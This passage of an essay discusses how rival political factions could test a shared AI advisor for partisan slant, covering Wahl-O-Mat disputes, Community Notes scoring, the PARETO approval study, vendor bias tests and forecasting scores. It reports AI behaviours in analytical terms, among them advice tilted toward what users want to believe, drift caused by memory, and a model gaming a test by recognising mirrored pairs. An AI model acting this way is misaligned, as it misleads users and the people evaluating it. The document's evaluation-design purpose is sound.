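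This prevents a common quarrel, because a party can hardly complain that the site misrepresents it when the party wrote the words. Two factions testing an AI advisor could borrow the idea by each writing the best short case for its own position. Markers would then compare the advisor's description of each position with what the faction wrote. This method won't work for questions such as how many jobs a minimum wage bill would eliminate, because a party is an authority on its own beliefs but not on the bill's effects.

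The parties controlled their own answers, but there were still disputes about which parties appeared and how. At first the site included only parties that were already in parliament or polled at about 3% or more. In September 2008 a Bavarian court stopped a state edition because it left out a small party, the ödp. The agency, bpb, replied in *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Bayern 2008 durch Einstweilige Verfügung gestoppt* (2008) that including every party would take about 100 statements and an hour of each user's time. The next year it opened the site to every party on the ballot and used 38 statements, according to its *Die Geschichte des Wahl-O-Mat*.

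The 2019 dispute was about how the Wahl-O-Mat displayed results. Forty-one parties took part in the edition for that year's European election, according to bpb's *Deutschlandstart des Wahl-O-Mat zum Aufkleben auf dem Bonner Europatag* (2019). Users could compare themselves with no more than eight parties at a time, and had to pick them before seeing any results. Volt Deutschland, a small party, argued that people would rarely pick a party they hadn't heard of.

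On 20 May, six days before the vote, an administrative court in Cologne agreed that the limit violated the parties' constitutional right to equal opportunity. Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, notes that the same court had allowed the limit in 2011. This time it found no good reason to make users choose parties before they knew how well each one matched their views. bpb switched the site off. The university team that helps to develop it regretted the shutdown, according to Ddorf-Aktuell's *HHU-Professor bedauert Abschaltung des Wahl-O-Mat*.

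bpb had told the court that it couldn't make the change in time for technical reasons, and the judges didn't find this credible. A month later, in bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), the agency explained that by "technical" it had meant the educational concept and not the software. By then it had settled the case and promised to change the site. Since that summer users have been able to compare themselves with all the parties at once.

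Volt wrote its own answers for the Wahl-O-Mat, but that didn't protect it from the operator's choice of layout. The factions testing an AI advisor should therefore agree on how to present the results as well as on the questions. They also have to decide what to do about small parties. Testing every pairing of 41 parties would take 820 sets of mirrored questions, but each small party could instead submit, say, ten pairs of questions comparing itself with a large one. Ten pairs are too few to measure slant, but they could expose an advisor that ignores the party or gets its programme wrong.

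### Notes that both sides find helpful

Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, lets users of the social network X help correct misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes, other volunteers rate them, and a note appears under the post only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, published the original formula. For rater *u* and note *n*, the predicted rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful, is:

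r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is how generous raters are overall, iᵤ is how lenient this rater is, and iₙ is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, which raises the prediction when the two lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions. Nobody labels the raters as left or right. A computer picks all of these values to fit the ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values that is five times heavier on μ, iᵤ and iₙ than on the viewpoints. As a result, shared viewpoints account for as much of the approval as they can, and only the rest counts towards iₙ. In the 2022 version, a note appeared if iₙ was at least 0.40.

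The following example uses invented numbers, with μ at 0.2, iᵤ at 0 and viewpoints of +1 for raters on the left and −1 for raters on the right.

| | Partisan note | Note with broad appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Own helpfulness, iₙ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Viewpoint, fₙ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Predicted rating from the left | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Predicted rating from the right | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average rating if 90% of raters are on the left | 0.82 | 0.78 |
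| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

The partisan note would win a simple vote because the left has more raters. Under the formula, extra raters on one side don't help the note.

Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter (now X), tested whether people outside the project agreed with the results. In an April 2022 survey, 64% of Twitter users found the selected notes helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans. In an earlier survey, the formula's choices beat those of simpler methods by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. Seeing a note also made people about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post, with no significant difference between the parties. The method narrowed the gap between the parties, but a large gap remained. These results predate many changes to X, so they may not describe its users today.

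Notes can also arrive too late to matter. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, criticises their slowness and reports that X began testing a new scoring method in November 2025. Its analysis was possible because X publishes the code and the ratings, a good precedent for publishing the marks given to an AI advisor.

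The formula also doesn't measure whether a note is true. If both sides share a mistake, a note that repeats it can score well, and an accurate note that one side dislikes may never appear. Wojcik and colleagues found that most notes were highly polarized. To keep out careless raters, they dropped anyone whose early ratings matched the provisional result less than 66% of the time. Together with a similar rule for note authors, this removed roughly half of the raters. The filtering may have improved quality, but it also gives raters a reason to guess what others will think. And because the formula places everyone on a single line, it may misrepresent a small faction whose opinions don't fit between left and right.

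If two factions used this method to choose test questions, each could block every question it disliked. The limit of 50 strikes is meant to prevent that, since neither faction can remove more than a fifth of the other's questions.

### Experts who train AI judges

Marking takes a lot of work if people do all of it. The sealed set alone produces 400 answers, and two people have to read each one. Forum AI, the firm Hall advises, wants to automate this work with AI judges that imitate experts.

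*We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how Forum AI's staff collect political questions and interview experts in intelligence, journalism, research and foreign policy about what makes a good answer. The staff turn the interviews into marking criteria, have the experts apply them to real AI answers, and revise any criteria on which careful experts disagree. They then adjust the AI judges until the judges' marks closely match the experts'. The hardest cases go to a bipartisan panel and the firm's leadership.

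Repeated practice marking is sensible, and the factions could copy it. But this is a company's description of its own product, and it gives no figures for how often the experts agree with each other or how often the judges agree with the experts. Any such figures would also need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If two markers each pass 80% of answers at random, they will agree 68% of the time, so 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

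A suspicious faction would also ask who chose the experts. Forum AI describes its team as bipartisan, but it picked the team itself. It would be safer to let each faction appoint its own markers, as with auditors. Forum AI also aims to capture the "central tendency of expert judgment", which could hide the disagreements that factions care about most. If 60% of the experts accept an answer and 40% reject it, both factions should see the split. Before using an AI judge, the factions should give it mirrored answers to mark, since the judge could be biased too.

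### Ways to spoil the test

A faction can use its strikes to protect an advisor that favours it. Suppose an advisor leans left and passes only the left-friendly half of 60 of the right's 250 pairs, while its results on the remaining pairs balance out. Over all 500 pairs, the difference would be 12 points. The left could try the right's questions on the advisor, strike 50 of the 60, and cut the difference to 10 pairs in 400, or 2.5 points, well within the margin of error. The factions should therefore publish the results for the struck pairs. If the advisor passed only the left-friendly half of all 50, the left would have to explain why it struck them.

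**Leaked questions.** Both drafting teams have read every sealed question, but a commitment can prove only that nobody changed the questions, not that nobody leaked them. The faction that expects to do well might leak questions to the developer, and the other might leak a few to get the result thrown out. The best protection is to publish the fingerprints of the model and its instructions before drafting begins, because a model fixed before the questions were written can't have been trained on them. If the developer keeps updating the system, the factions can hold half of the sealed pairs in reserve for a second test, although each half would then have a margin of about 9 points.

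Developers can train the next version of the advisor on the 200 public pairs. Since the sealed pairs were chosen by lottery, the two sets should be about equally hard. If the advisor passes 90% of the public questions but only 80% of the sealed ones, it was probably trained on the public set. The comparison won't reveal a model that has learned to recognise mirrored pairs in general and behaves well only on those, because its score would rise on both sets. Forethought recommends changing the test methods from time to time. For instance, the factions could hide the two halves of a pair in ordinary tasks, such as summarising a briefing for a legislator.

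Two cautious factions could fill the test with trivial, uncontroversial questions, such as when Congress passed a law, and the advisor would get an excellent score. Fixing the number of pairs per topic beforehand makes this harder. The factions could also follow the Wahl-O-Mat's editors and favour questions on which the two sides gave different answers. Many of those pairs will carry the "disputed" label, so the factions should report the results for disputed pairs separately. If 150 of the 200 sealed pairs are disputed, the score on agreed facts rests on only 50 pairs, with a margin of error of about 12 points.

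## Measuring slant on questions of value

Mirrored pairs test whether an advisor treats matching requests from both sides alike, which is one standard of neutrality. Researchers and AI companies use others too, and an advisor can meet one while failing another. The choice of standard matters most on questions of value, such as whether a $15 minimum wage is worth the jobs that might be lost, because no later event will show which answer was right.

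| Standard | What counts as failure | What can pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to answer | Taking any position | An advisor that is no use to anyone |
| Equal space | Giving one side more words or arguments | A strong case for one side beside a feeble one for the other |
| Mirrored requests | Helping one side better than the other | Volunteering one side's arguments when nobody asked for a side |
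| Covering all reasonable views | Leaving out a view that many people hold | A long answer that mentions every view and belittles some |
| No perceived slant | Readers think the answer favours a party | An evasive answer that offends nobody |
| Maximum equal approval | Another answer would please one side more at no cost to the other, or please both more equally | A false statement that both sides like |

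In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Berkeley researcher Jonathan Stray rejects the idea, which some people favour, that an advisor should never change anyone's mind. A developer could train such an advisor by penalising every shift in people's voting intentions. But good arguments sometimes ought to change minds, so the model would learn to hide them or lie. On the minimum wage, it would have to withhold the Congressional Budget Office's job estimate from any supporter who might find it persuasive.

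Stray adapts his standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, from Wikipedia. Wikipedia asks editors to write articles that all the major participants in a dispute can accept as an accurate account of their views, even if they disagree with each other.

### Maximum equal approval, with an example

The formal definition comes from Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. Let L(y) be the left's average approval of an answer y, and R(y) the right's, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other available answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The maximum equal approval answer is then:

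y* = the answer on the frontier with the smallest |L(y) − R(y)|

Suppose someone asks whether Congress should raise the minimum wage to $15, and there are four candidate answers. The ratings are invented.

| Answer | Left's approval | Right's approval | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Argues for the increase | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.33 | Yes |
| B. Gives both cases, starting with job losses | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 | Yes |
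| C. Gives both cases, starting with poverty | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | Yes |
| D. Declines to answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | No |

Answer D has no gap, but both sides prefer B and C to it, so it isn't on the frontier. Of the other three, B wins because it has the smallest gap.

Another reasonable formula scores each answer by its approval from the side that likes it less, and under it C wins by 0.61 to 0.60. If raters could score every possible answer, the two formulas would normally agree, because both would choose the point on the frontier where the sides approve equally. With only four candidates they can pick different answers, and here the left would prefer the formula that picks C and the right the one that picks B. The factions therefore need to choose the formula before they see any ratings.

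The factions also need raters with no reason to exaggerate. Under the second formula, the right could replace C with B by marking C down from 0.61 to 0.59. More generally, a faction that is hard to please gets answers closer to its taste. Party activists would gain from exaggerating, but people paid a few dollars to take part in a study would not, so the factions should draw raters at random from each party's voters.

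### What happened when people rated the answers

Stray and colleagues tested the definition on 7,434 Americans and published the results as a dataset called PARETO. It covers 20 issues that are mainly about values, including abortion, gun control and a $15 minimum wage. For each issue, they collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral to heated. One was "How does raising minimum wage to $15 an hour benefit anyone?"

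Five models wrote "default" answers to every question, in about 150 words and with no special instructions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for each side and a balanced answer. For the balanced answer, it shortened the two one-sided answers to paragraphs of equal length and put them between a neutral opening and a closing sentence about the trade-off. Each side's case came first half the time.

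Each participant gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The main measure was how strongly they agreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it had maximum equal approval |
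|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |
| Conservative only | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Liberal only | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |

These scores are averages, so 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. A score of 0.75 corresponds to "agree", and the balanced answer scored slightly below that with both sides. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides.

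Each side's approval was 0.06 (about 8%) lower for the balanced answer than for one that took its side. For two factions choosing an advisor, it may be more useful to compare the balanced answer with the default answers they would otherwise get. Replacing GPT-5.4's default with the balanced answer would raise conservatives' approval by 0.08 and lower that of liberals, whom the default suits, by only 0.03.

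Balanced answers did much worse than average on some questions. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got the balanced answer instead of one on their own side. On moving money from the police to social services, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Because both cases were the same length, Stray and colleagues conclude that these people objected to seeing the other side's case at all. That is plausible, but cases of equal length can still differ in strength, and shortening may have weakened the case against abortion more than the opposing case. Letting each faction write its own paragraph, as German parties do for the Wahl-O-Mat, would help to separate the two explanations.

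People could also dislike a balanced answer but still accept that it was fair. Average agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" fell by no more than 2% between one-sided and balanced answers. Stray's original proposal was closer to this question, because raters would judge whether an answer fairly includes their perspective among others.

Grok shows why a small gap isn't enough. Both sides approved of its default answers almost equally on average, but those answers were on the frontier for only one issue in 20. On the rest, some other answer did at least as well with both sides and better with one. Grok's slant also changed direction from issue to issue. Liberals liked its answers more on abortion and universal basic income, and conservatives liked them more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. A party that cares mainly about immigration would learn little from an average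 across issues.

The results for single issues are imprecise. Each kind of answer got about 93 ratings per side on each issue. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.3, which is a guess, the margin of error on the gap between the sides is about 0.09, so some of the balanced answer's 12 wins could be luck. Over all 20 issues, the margin shrinks to about 0.02, which makes GPT-5.4's gap of 0.12 distinguishable from zero, but not the balanced answer's gap of 0.01.

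The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. Most were women, their average age was 40, and all lived in the United States. They read short answers that the models wrote with step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the study can't show how people would react to a long briefing on a bill. The study also measured only approval. People sometimes approved of an answer that taught them something unwelcome, as when one participant liked Gemini's answer on the minimum wage because "It can hurt people as well", but nobody checked whether the answers were accurate.

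### Why tests rank the same models differently

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had already tried a simpler measure in 2025 by asking people which way an answer leaned. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison 2025) reports that they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to more than 10,000 Americans. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's.

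Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture*, a post on his newsletter Free Systems, that the ranking soon changed. By late summer 2025, people rated Elon Musk's Grok as the most left-leaning major model, although Musk promotes it as an alternative to "woke" AI. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted.

That seems to conflict with PARETO, in which people gave the highest approval to answers that took their own side. The difference may come from the wording, with people taking "I approve" to mean that they agree with an answer, and a question about quality to be about how good it is. Hall suggests in another post, Free Systems' *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, that people may want neutral answers when they think about it and agreeable ones in the moment. If so, a shared advisor could do well in surveys and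 still lose its users to more flattering products.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also found that telling a model to be neutral made its answers seem less slanted and use more words such as "complex" and "balance". An operator could therefore improve an advisor's score partly by changing its tone, which is a reason not to rely on perceived slant alone.

The companies test their own models with AI graders. Anthropic sends a model matching requests from the left and the right and has Claude judge whether both got equally good help. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic ranked two competitors' models above its own, which is slight evidence against the suspicion that it designed the test to win. It acknowledged that "there is no agreed-upon definition of political bias", according to Axios'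 *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists five faults that OpenAI looks for when it measures bias: dismissing the user's opinion, amplifying it, offering the model's own opinions, covering the sides unequally, and refusing without need. The company reported that GPT-5 had about 30% less bias than its earlier models. An advisor can therefore lose marks for agreeing too eagerly with a user, a fault that tests comparing the left with the right can miss.

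In June 2026 *The Washington Post* instead counted how often a model gave only one side's arguments. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, as did 70% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides 93% of the time. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave purely left-leaning answers twelve times as often as purely right-leaning ones.

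Vetto, a company with its own neutrality benchmark, tested AI models with conversations of 26 to 30 messages instead of single questions. Another AI played the user, and a panel of four models graded the results.

| Developer | Anthropic's test: even-handedness | PARETO: liberal approval minus conservative | *Washington Post*: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Vetto: conversations passed |
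|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 97% | 0.07 | 7% | 30% |
| xAI (Grok) | 96% | 0.01 | 40% | 72% |
| Anthropic | 94% | 0.06 | 43% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 0.12 | 80% | 34% |
| Meta | 66% | 0.10 | not tested | not tested |

The first two columns cover different versions of the models, but the last two cover the same ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first in the *Post*'s test and last of these four in Vetto's, while Grok 4.3 did best in Vetto's and gave one-sided answers fairly often in the *Post*'s. A model that presents both sides in reply to a single question may still give way when a user pushes it for twenty messages. That would explain Gemini's results, though Vetto is describing its own product, and its graders may be biased.

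The difference between matching requests and open questions also explains how OpenAI's models could score 89% in one test and give only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time in another. A model that writes good essays both for and against the death penalty when users request them is even-handed by Anthropic's standard. But the same model may argue only for abolition when someone asks whether to keep the death penalty. Legislators would make both kinds of request, so a shared advisor has to pass both kinds of test.

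Graders disagree as well. When Anthropic had GPT-5 mark 250 of the same prompts, its marks differed most from Claude's on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one merely noted that the issue was complex, while Claude marked such pairs down. Hall objects to AI graders more generally. He and his colleagues found that AI graders' marks often differ from people's, and he thinks few voters will believe a company that grades its own product.

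OpenAI's models had the largest left slant in three of these tests (the first perceived-slant survey, PARETO and the *Post*'s), although the tests had different designs and the model versions changed. That agreement is better evidence than any single score. How the other companies rank depends so much on the standard used that two factions could each find a respectable test that favours the model they already prefer. The companies have all released newer models, so the factions would need to rerun the tests on the version they plan to use.

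Slant also looks different in other countries. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that popular chatbots favoured parties in the centre or left of centre when Danish researchers tested them with a candidate quiz from the 2022 election. In Japan, according to Stanford APARC, five models overwhelmingly directed voters with left-wing opinions to the Communist Party. The researchers on that study think this happened partly because of which sources the models could reach. If so, two factions could approve a model's training and its instructions and still get slanted advice from its web searches.

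### Whether both factions get the same advisor

All of these tests assume that everyone who asks a question gets much the same answer. But in the Algorithms+Elections Project's audit of 160 ChatGPT users, memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party. The participants lived in five states with competitive Senate races, and each account received every question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, so the researchers needed the repeats to separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation.

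Two AI judges from different companies rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory. The average shift was a tenth of a standard deviation, or a little under 0.1 points on this scale. Memory would therefore add less than 0.2 points of difference between the answers a Democrat and a Republican get to the same question.

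The shift in a single case could be much larger. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on, which recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices, the rating went from −1.5 to 0 with memory on, so the answer moved towards his party and became more even. Some of the movement in any one case may be due to chance. The judges found two outright voting recommendations, both with memory on.

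Even with memory off, a chatbot can often still access a user's name, rough location and records of past use. The judges were also AI systems, which have the weakness that Hall describes. The effect is small, but it came from an ordinary product that nobody had designed to divide voters.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) presents an economic model of an AI that knows more about the facts than the user does. The AI's objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe.

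A user who understands this can correct for the predictable part of the tilt, but still learns less. Suppose an advisor tells supporters of a higher minimum wage that "few" jobs will be lost, whether the true number is 0.5 million or 1.5 million. A supporter who knows about this habit will distrust the word, but she can't tell which number is true. Users who don't know about it believe the flattering answers, so the factual beliefs of users on opposite sides diverge.

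The tilt does the most damage when people's wishes and beliefs conflict. The AI has little reason to distort its answer to a voter who wants the increase and already believes it is harmless. It has more reason to reassure a voter who wants the increase but fears for jobs, and she most needs an honest answer because it might change her vote.

Egorov and Sonin's model also yields a test that works even when nobody knows the true answer. The factions could ask the advisor the same question many times, varying what they tell it about the user's hopes and beliefs. Comparing the answers would show how much the advice depends on the facts and how much on her wishes. A shared advisor should give the same estimate every time, and the operator can make that more likely by removing memory and anything else that identifies the user.

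People will still want to know what a fact means for someone with their values. Hall would have them choose a political perspective openly. He built a small website that first answers a question neutrally, then offers answers to the same question from a menu of labelled viewpoints, which he suggests political groups could write themselves. Federal purchasing rules permit this because they allow partisan answers that the user asks for. A shared advisor could likewise give one common answer that both factions can quote, followed by separate commentary from each.

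### The objection that neutrality is impossible

Critics argue that no standard of neutrality can work, because every answer has to include some facts and leave out others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues accept much of this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), and treat neutrality as a matter of degree. Stray and colleagues also concede that an AI has to take some views, but they argue that the purpose of neutrality is to let opponents keep trusting the same source. An advisor can serve that purpose without being perfectly neutral, provided its slant is small enough for both factions to tolerate and they can measure it.

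A more serious charge is false balance, meaning that a rule which rewards presenting both sides rewards it even when one side is wrong. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Musk's tweets or Hitler had harmed society more, and it replied that each person should decide. The Decoder makes a similar complaint about the *Post*'s test. On some topics, it argues, the right-leaning position conflicts with the scientific consensus, so a model would have to distort the facts to present both sides as equals.

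Few participants in PARETO complained of false balance. They strongly disliked 4% of the balanced answers, and in 10% of those cases their comments mentioned false balance, or about one rating in 250. One wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". But Stray and colleagues had chosen issues that depend on values, where false balance is least likely. If they had asked whether vaccines cause autism, the complaint would probably have been common and justified.

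Stray and colleagues hope that equal approval will itself make answers more accurate, because each side will mark down misleading claims by the other. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test, and it could easily fail when one side holds a mistaken belief. If supporters of a higher minimum wage are sure that it causes no job losses, they will mark down an accurate summary of the evidence, and the answer with maximum equal approval may play down the losses.

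Two factions can avoid most of this problem by requiring every candidate answer to include the advisor's findings on jobs and poverty, with their uncertainty, before the raters choose among them. In the formula, this removes the inaccurate answers before anyone looks for the frontier. The raters' approval then determines how the advisor presents the trade-off, but what it reports about jobs still depends on the evidence.

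Someone still has to decide which opinions count as a side. Stray and colleagues would include any position that enough people hold, whether or not it is plausible. Under one method they suggest, an answer with room for *k* positions must represent any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. If there is room for five, a group needs a fifth of the population to qualify. This threshold keeps out most fringe theories, but it would also have kept out many reforms when they were new.

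Another objection is that equal treatment helps whoever already has power. Stray and colleagues reply that their standard gives a small side the same weight as a large one, and that opponents rarely agree on which of them is more powerful. The second reply matters more here, because if the advisor favoured the weaker faction, both would claim to be the weaker one.

Factions could also disagree about whether a question is one of fact or of value. A faction that expects the evidence to count against it has a motive to call the question one of value, so that its own case gets half the answer. "Would the bill reduce employment?" is clearly about fact and "Is the bill worth it?" is clearly about value, but "Is the minimum wage too low?" could be read as either. When the factions agree on the wording of the questions, they can settle this by splitting any disputed question into a factual part and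 a part about values.

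## Keeping and using a public forecasting record

Forecasts are a better check on the advisor's accuracy than approval ratings, because both factions can eventually compare them with what happened. Approval ratings only measure whether an answer pleases both factions. If the advisor forecasts a 30% chance that unemployment will pass 5% by June, they can look up the official figure in July. They can do this without understanding how the model works or trusting the people who audited it.

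### Rules for the record

An advisor that picked its own questions could pick easy ones, on which almost any advisor would look accurate. Harford (2026) points out in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that it is much easier to forecast whether Scotland will declare independence within a few weeks than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030.

ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasting, takes this choice away from the forecaster. Each round has 500 questions, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the test's data. Software generates half of them from databases, such as those of economic statistics and share prices, and the other half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets. Some easy questions still get in. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so traders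 already thought them nearly settled.

Two factions could take half of their questions from scheduled releases of official statistics and each nominate a quarter. The operator would remove any question whose answer both factions' staff thought at least 95% certain, and a lottery would then pick from the rest.

The Prediction Archive, a public database, instead uses an AI to find and score predictions that people have already published. The economist Alex Tabarrok was surprised to find that it ranked him first in the world. In *The Prediction Archive*, Tabarrok (2026) warns that some of what the AI counts as predictions seem to be remarks about current events. Searching published work may be the only way to score pundits who never agreed to a test, but factions setting up an advisor can set the questions beforehand.

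The operator should publish each forecast with its date before the outcome is known. Tests on past events are a poor substitute because the answer can leak in through the model's training data or web searches, as *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) notes. Some forecasts could also affect the outcome. If the advisor gives a bill a 10% chance of passing, the bill's supporters may give up. For such questions, the operator can first publish a cryptographic commitment to the forecast, then publish the forecast once the outcome is known.

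Nobody may delete a forecast, even after the advisor updates it. The parties score the forecast that was current on each of the dates they chose in advance, such as 180 and 30 days before the deadline, so that the advisor can't improve its score by updating the night before. To discourage skipped questions, ForecastBench enters 50% for any missing forecast and leaves out systems that skip more than 5% of the questions.

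The last rule concerns the resolver, the person or body that declares what happened. Each question should name the data source and the release that will settle it, since the first estimate of monthly jobs often differs from the revised one. The resolver needs the power to cancel questions that turn out to be ambiguous. Metaculus, a forecasting website, annulled 30 of 327 questions in a tournament for AI forecasters in spring 2026. The resolver should decide without seeing the forecasts, because someone who had seen them could hide a slant by choosing which questions to cancel.

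### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecasts and what happened. If *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, then over *N* questions:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. An advisor can expect a better score by reporting what it believes. If it believes an event has a 70% chance, its expected score is 0.21 if it says 70% and 0.25 if it says 90% to sound more decisive.

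The following table covers 100 invented questions, on each of which a "yes" would suit the left.

| Forecast | Questions | Resolved yes | Share that resolved yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 30 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 14 | 0.7 |
| All (average 0.58) | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

The Brier score here is 0.242, and it splits into three parts:

- **Calibration error, 0.008.** This is the squared gap between the forecast and the share that resolved yes, averaged over all the questions. The first two rows are each off by 0.1 and the third is exact, so the sum is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.01.
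- **Resolution, 0.016.** This is how far the share in each row is from the overall share of 0.5, again squared and averaged. It measures how well the advisor separates likely events from unlikely ones.
- **Base uncertainty, 0.25.** This is the overall share of yes multiplied by the share of no, and it depends only on the questions.

The score is calibration error minus resolution plus base uncertainty, or 0.008 − 0.016 + 0.25 = 0.242. This advisor is fairly well calibrated but scores barely better than forecasting 50% every time, because its forecasts seldom stray far from 50%.

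Scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable because the sets can differ in base uncertainty. If only 5% of events happen, an advisor that forecasts 5% every time scores 0.048 without showing any skill at distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't.

### Directional error

Suppose that half of 100 questions resolve in the left's favour. One advisor always gives the left's outcome 60%, and another always gives it 40%. Both have a Brier score of 0.26, so a league table would rank them equal even though they are biased in opposite directions. An advisor that always gave 50% would score 0.25, only 0.01 better. In general, adding the same tilt to every forecast of a well-calibrated advisor raises its Brier score by the square of the tilt, so a small tilt barely changes the score.

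Rivals therefore need a separate measure. Directional error is the average amount by which forecasts overstate outcomes that suit one faction:

D = (1/N) Σ (p − o)

Here *p* is the forecast probability of the outcome that suits the left, so a positive D means the advisor overestimates the chances of outcomes that suit the left. Both factions have to record which outcome suits which side before they see the forecast.

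In the table above, the average forecast was 0.58 and half of the questions resolved yes, so the tilt is 0.08. Luck could explain a tilt of this size. If the forecasts were right, each outcome would have a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which averages 0.234 over the 100 questions. The standard error of the tilt is then √(0.234/100), or about 0.05. An advisor with no tilt would show a gap of 0.08 or more in either direction about one time in ten.

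Chance affects the results less when forecasts are closer to 0% or 100%. If the average variance were 0.15, the standard error would be 0.039 and a tilt of 0.08 would just pass the usual significance test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true tilt of 0.05, the factions would then need (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15 / 0.05², or about 470 questions.

That figure assumes the questions are independent, and political questions often aren't. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares their forecasts for 16 elections with those of traders on Polymarket. The day before the vote, the traders gave the Democrat a 43% chance of winning in Iowa, 53% in Kansas, 74% in Ohio and 75% in Michigan. The superforecasters gave the Democrat better odds in all four races, and all four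 won. These could be four separate successes, or a single polling error could have misled the market in all four races. The company also mentions races where the market was closer, including Maine and Nebraska.

If questions come in groups of *m* and the errors within a group have a correlation of *r*, a standard correction multiplies the number of questions needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For groups of ten with a correlation of 0.2, that is 2.8 times as many questions.

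| True tilt | Independent questions needed | Needed in groups of ten, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 120 | 330 |
| 0.05 | 470 | 1,300 |
| 0.03 | 1,300 | 3,700 |

Metaculus scored 297 questions in 14 weeks. At that pace, scoring 1,300 questions would take about 14 months. If only a fifth of the questions had a clear political direction, scoring 1,300 of that kind would take six years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before then.

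The factions don't have to start again with each new version. If the old and new versions forecast the same open questions, the outcomes cancel out, so the difference between their directional errors equals the difference between their average forecasts. Both sides can calculate it the same day. If the old version tilted toward the left by 0.01 and the new version's forecasts are on average 0.04 more favorable to the left, the best estimate of the new version's tilt is 0.05.

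A measured tilt can also come from errors that are not partisan. Two-thirds of the yes/no questions in the Metaculus tournament resolved no, so an advisor that overestimates how often things happen will give "yes" too high a probability on all kinds of questions. If it does so by 0.05, and "yes" suits the left on 80 questions out of 100, it will appear to favour the left by 0.03. Writing half of the questions so that "yes" suits the right removes this apparent tilt. An advisor whose economic forecasts are too optimistic will seem to favour whichever party is in power. The factions can distinguish this from partisan slant only after a change of government.

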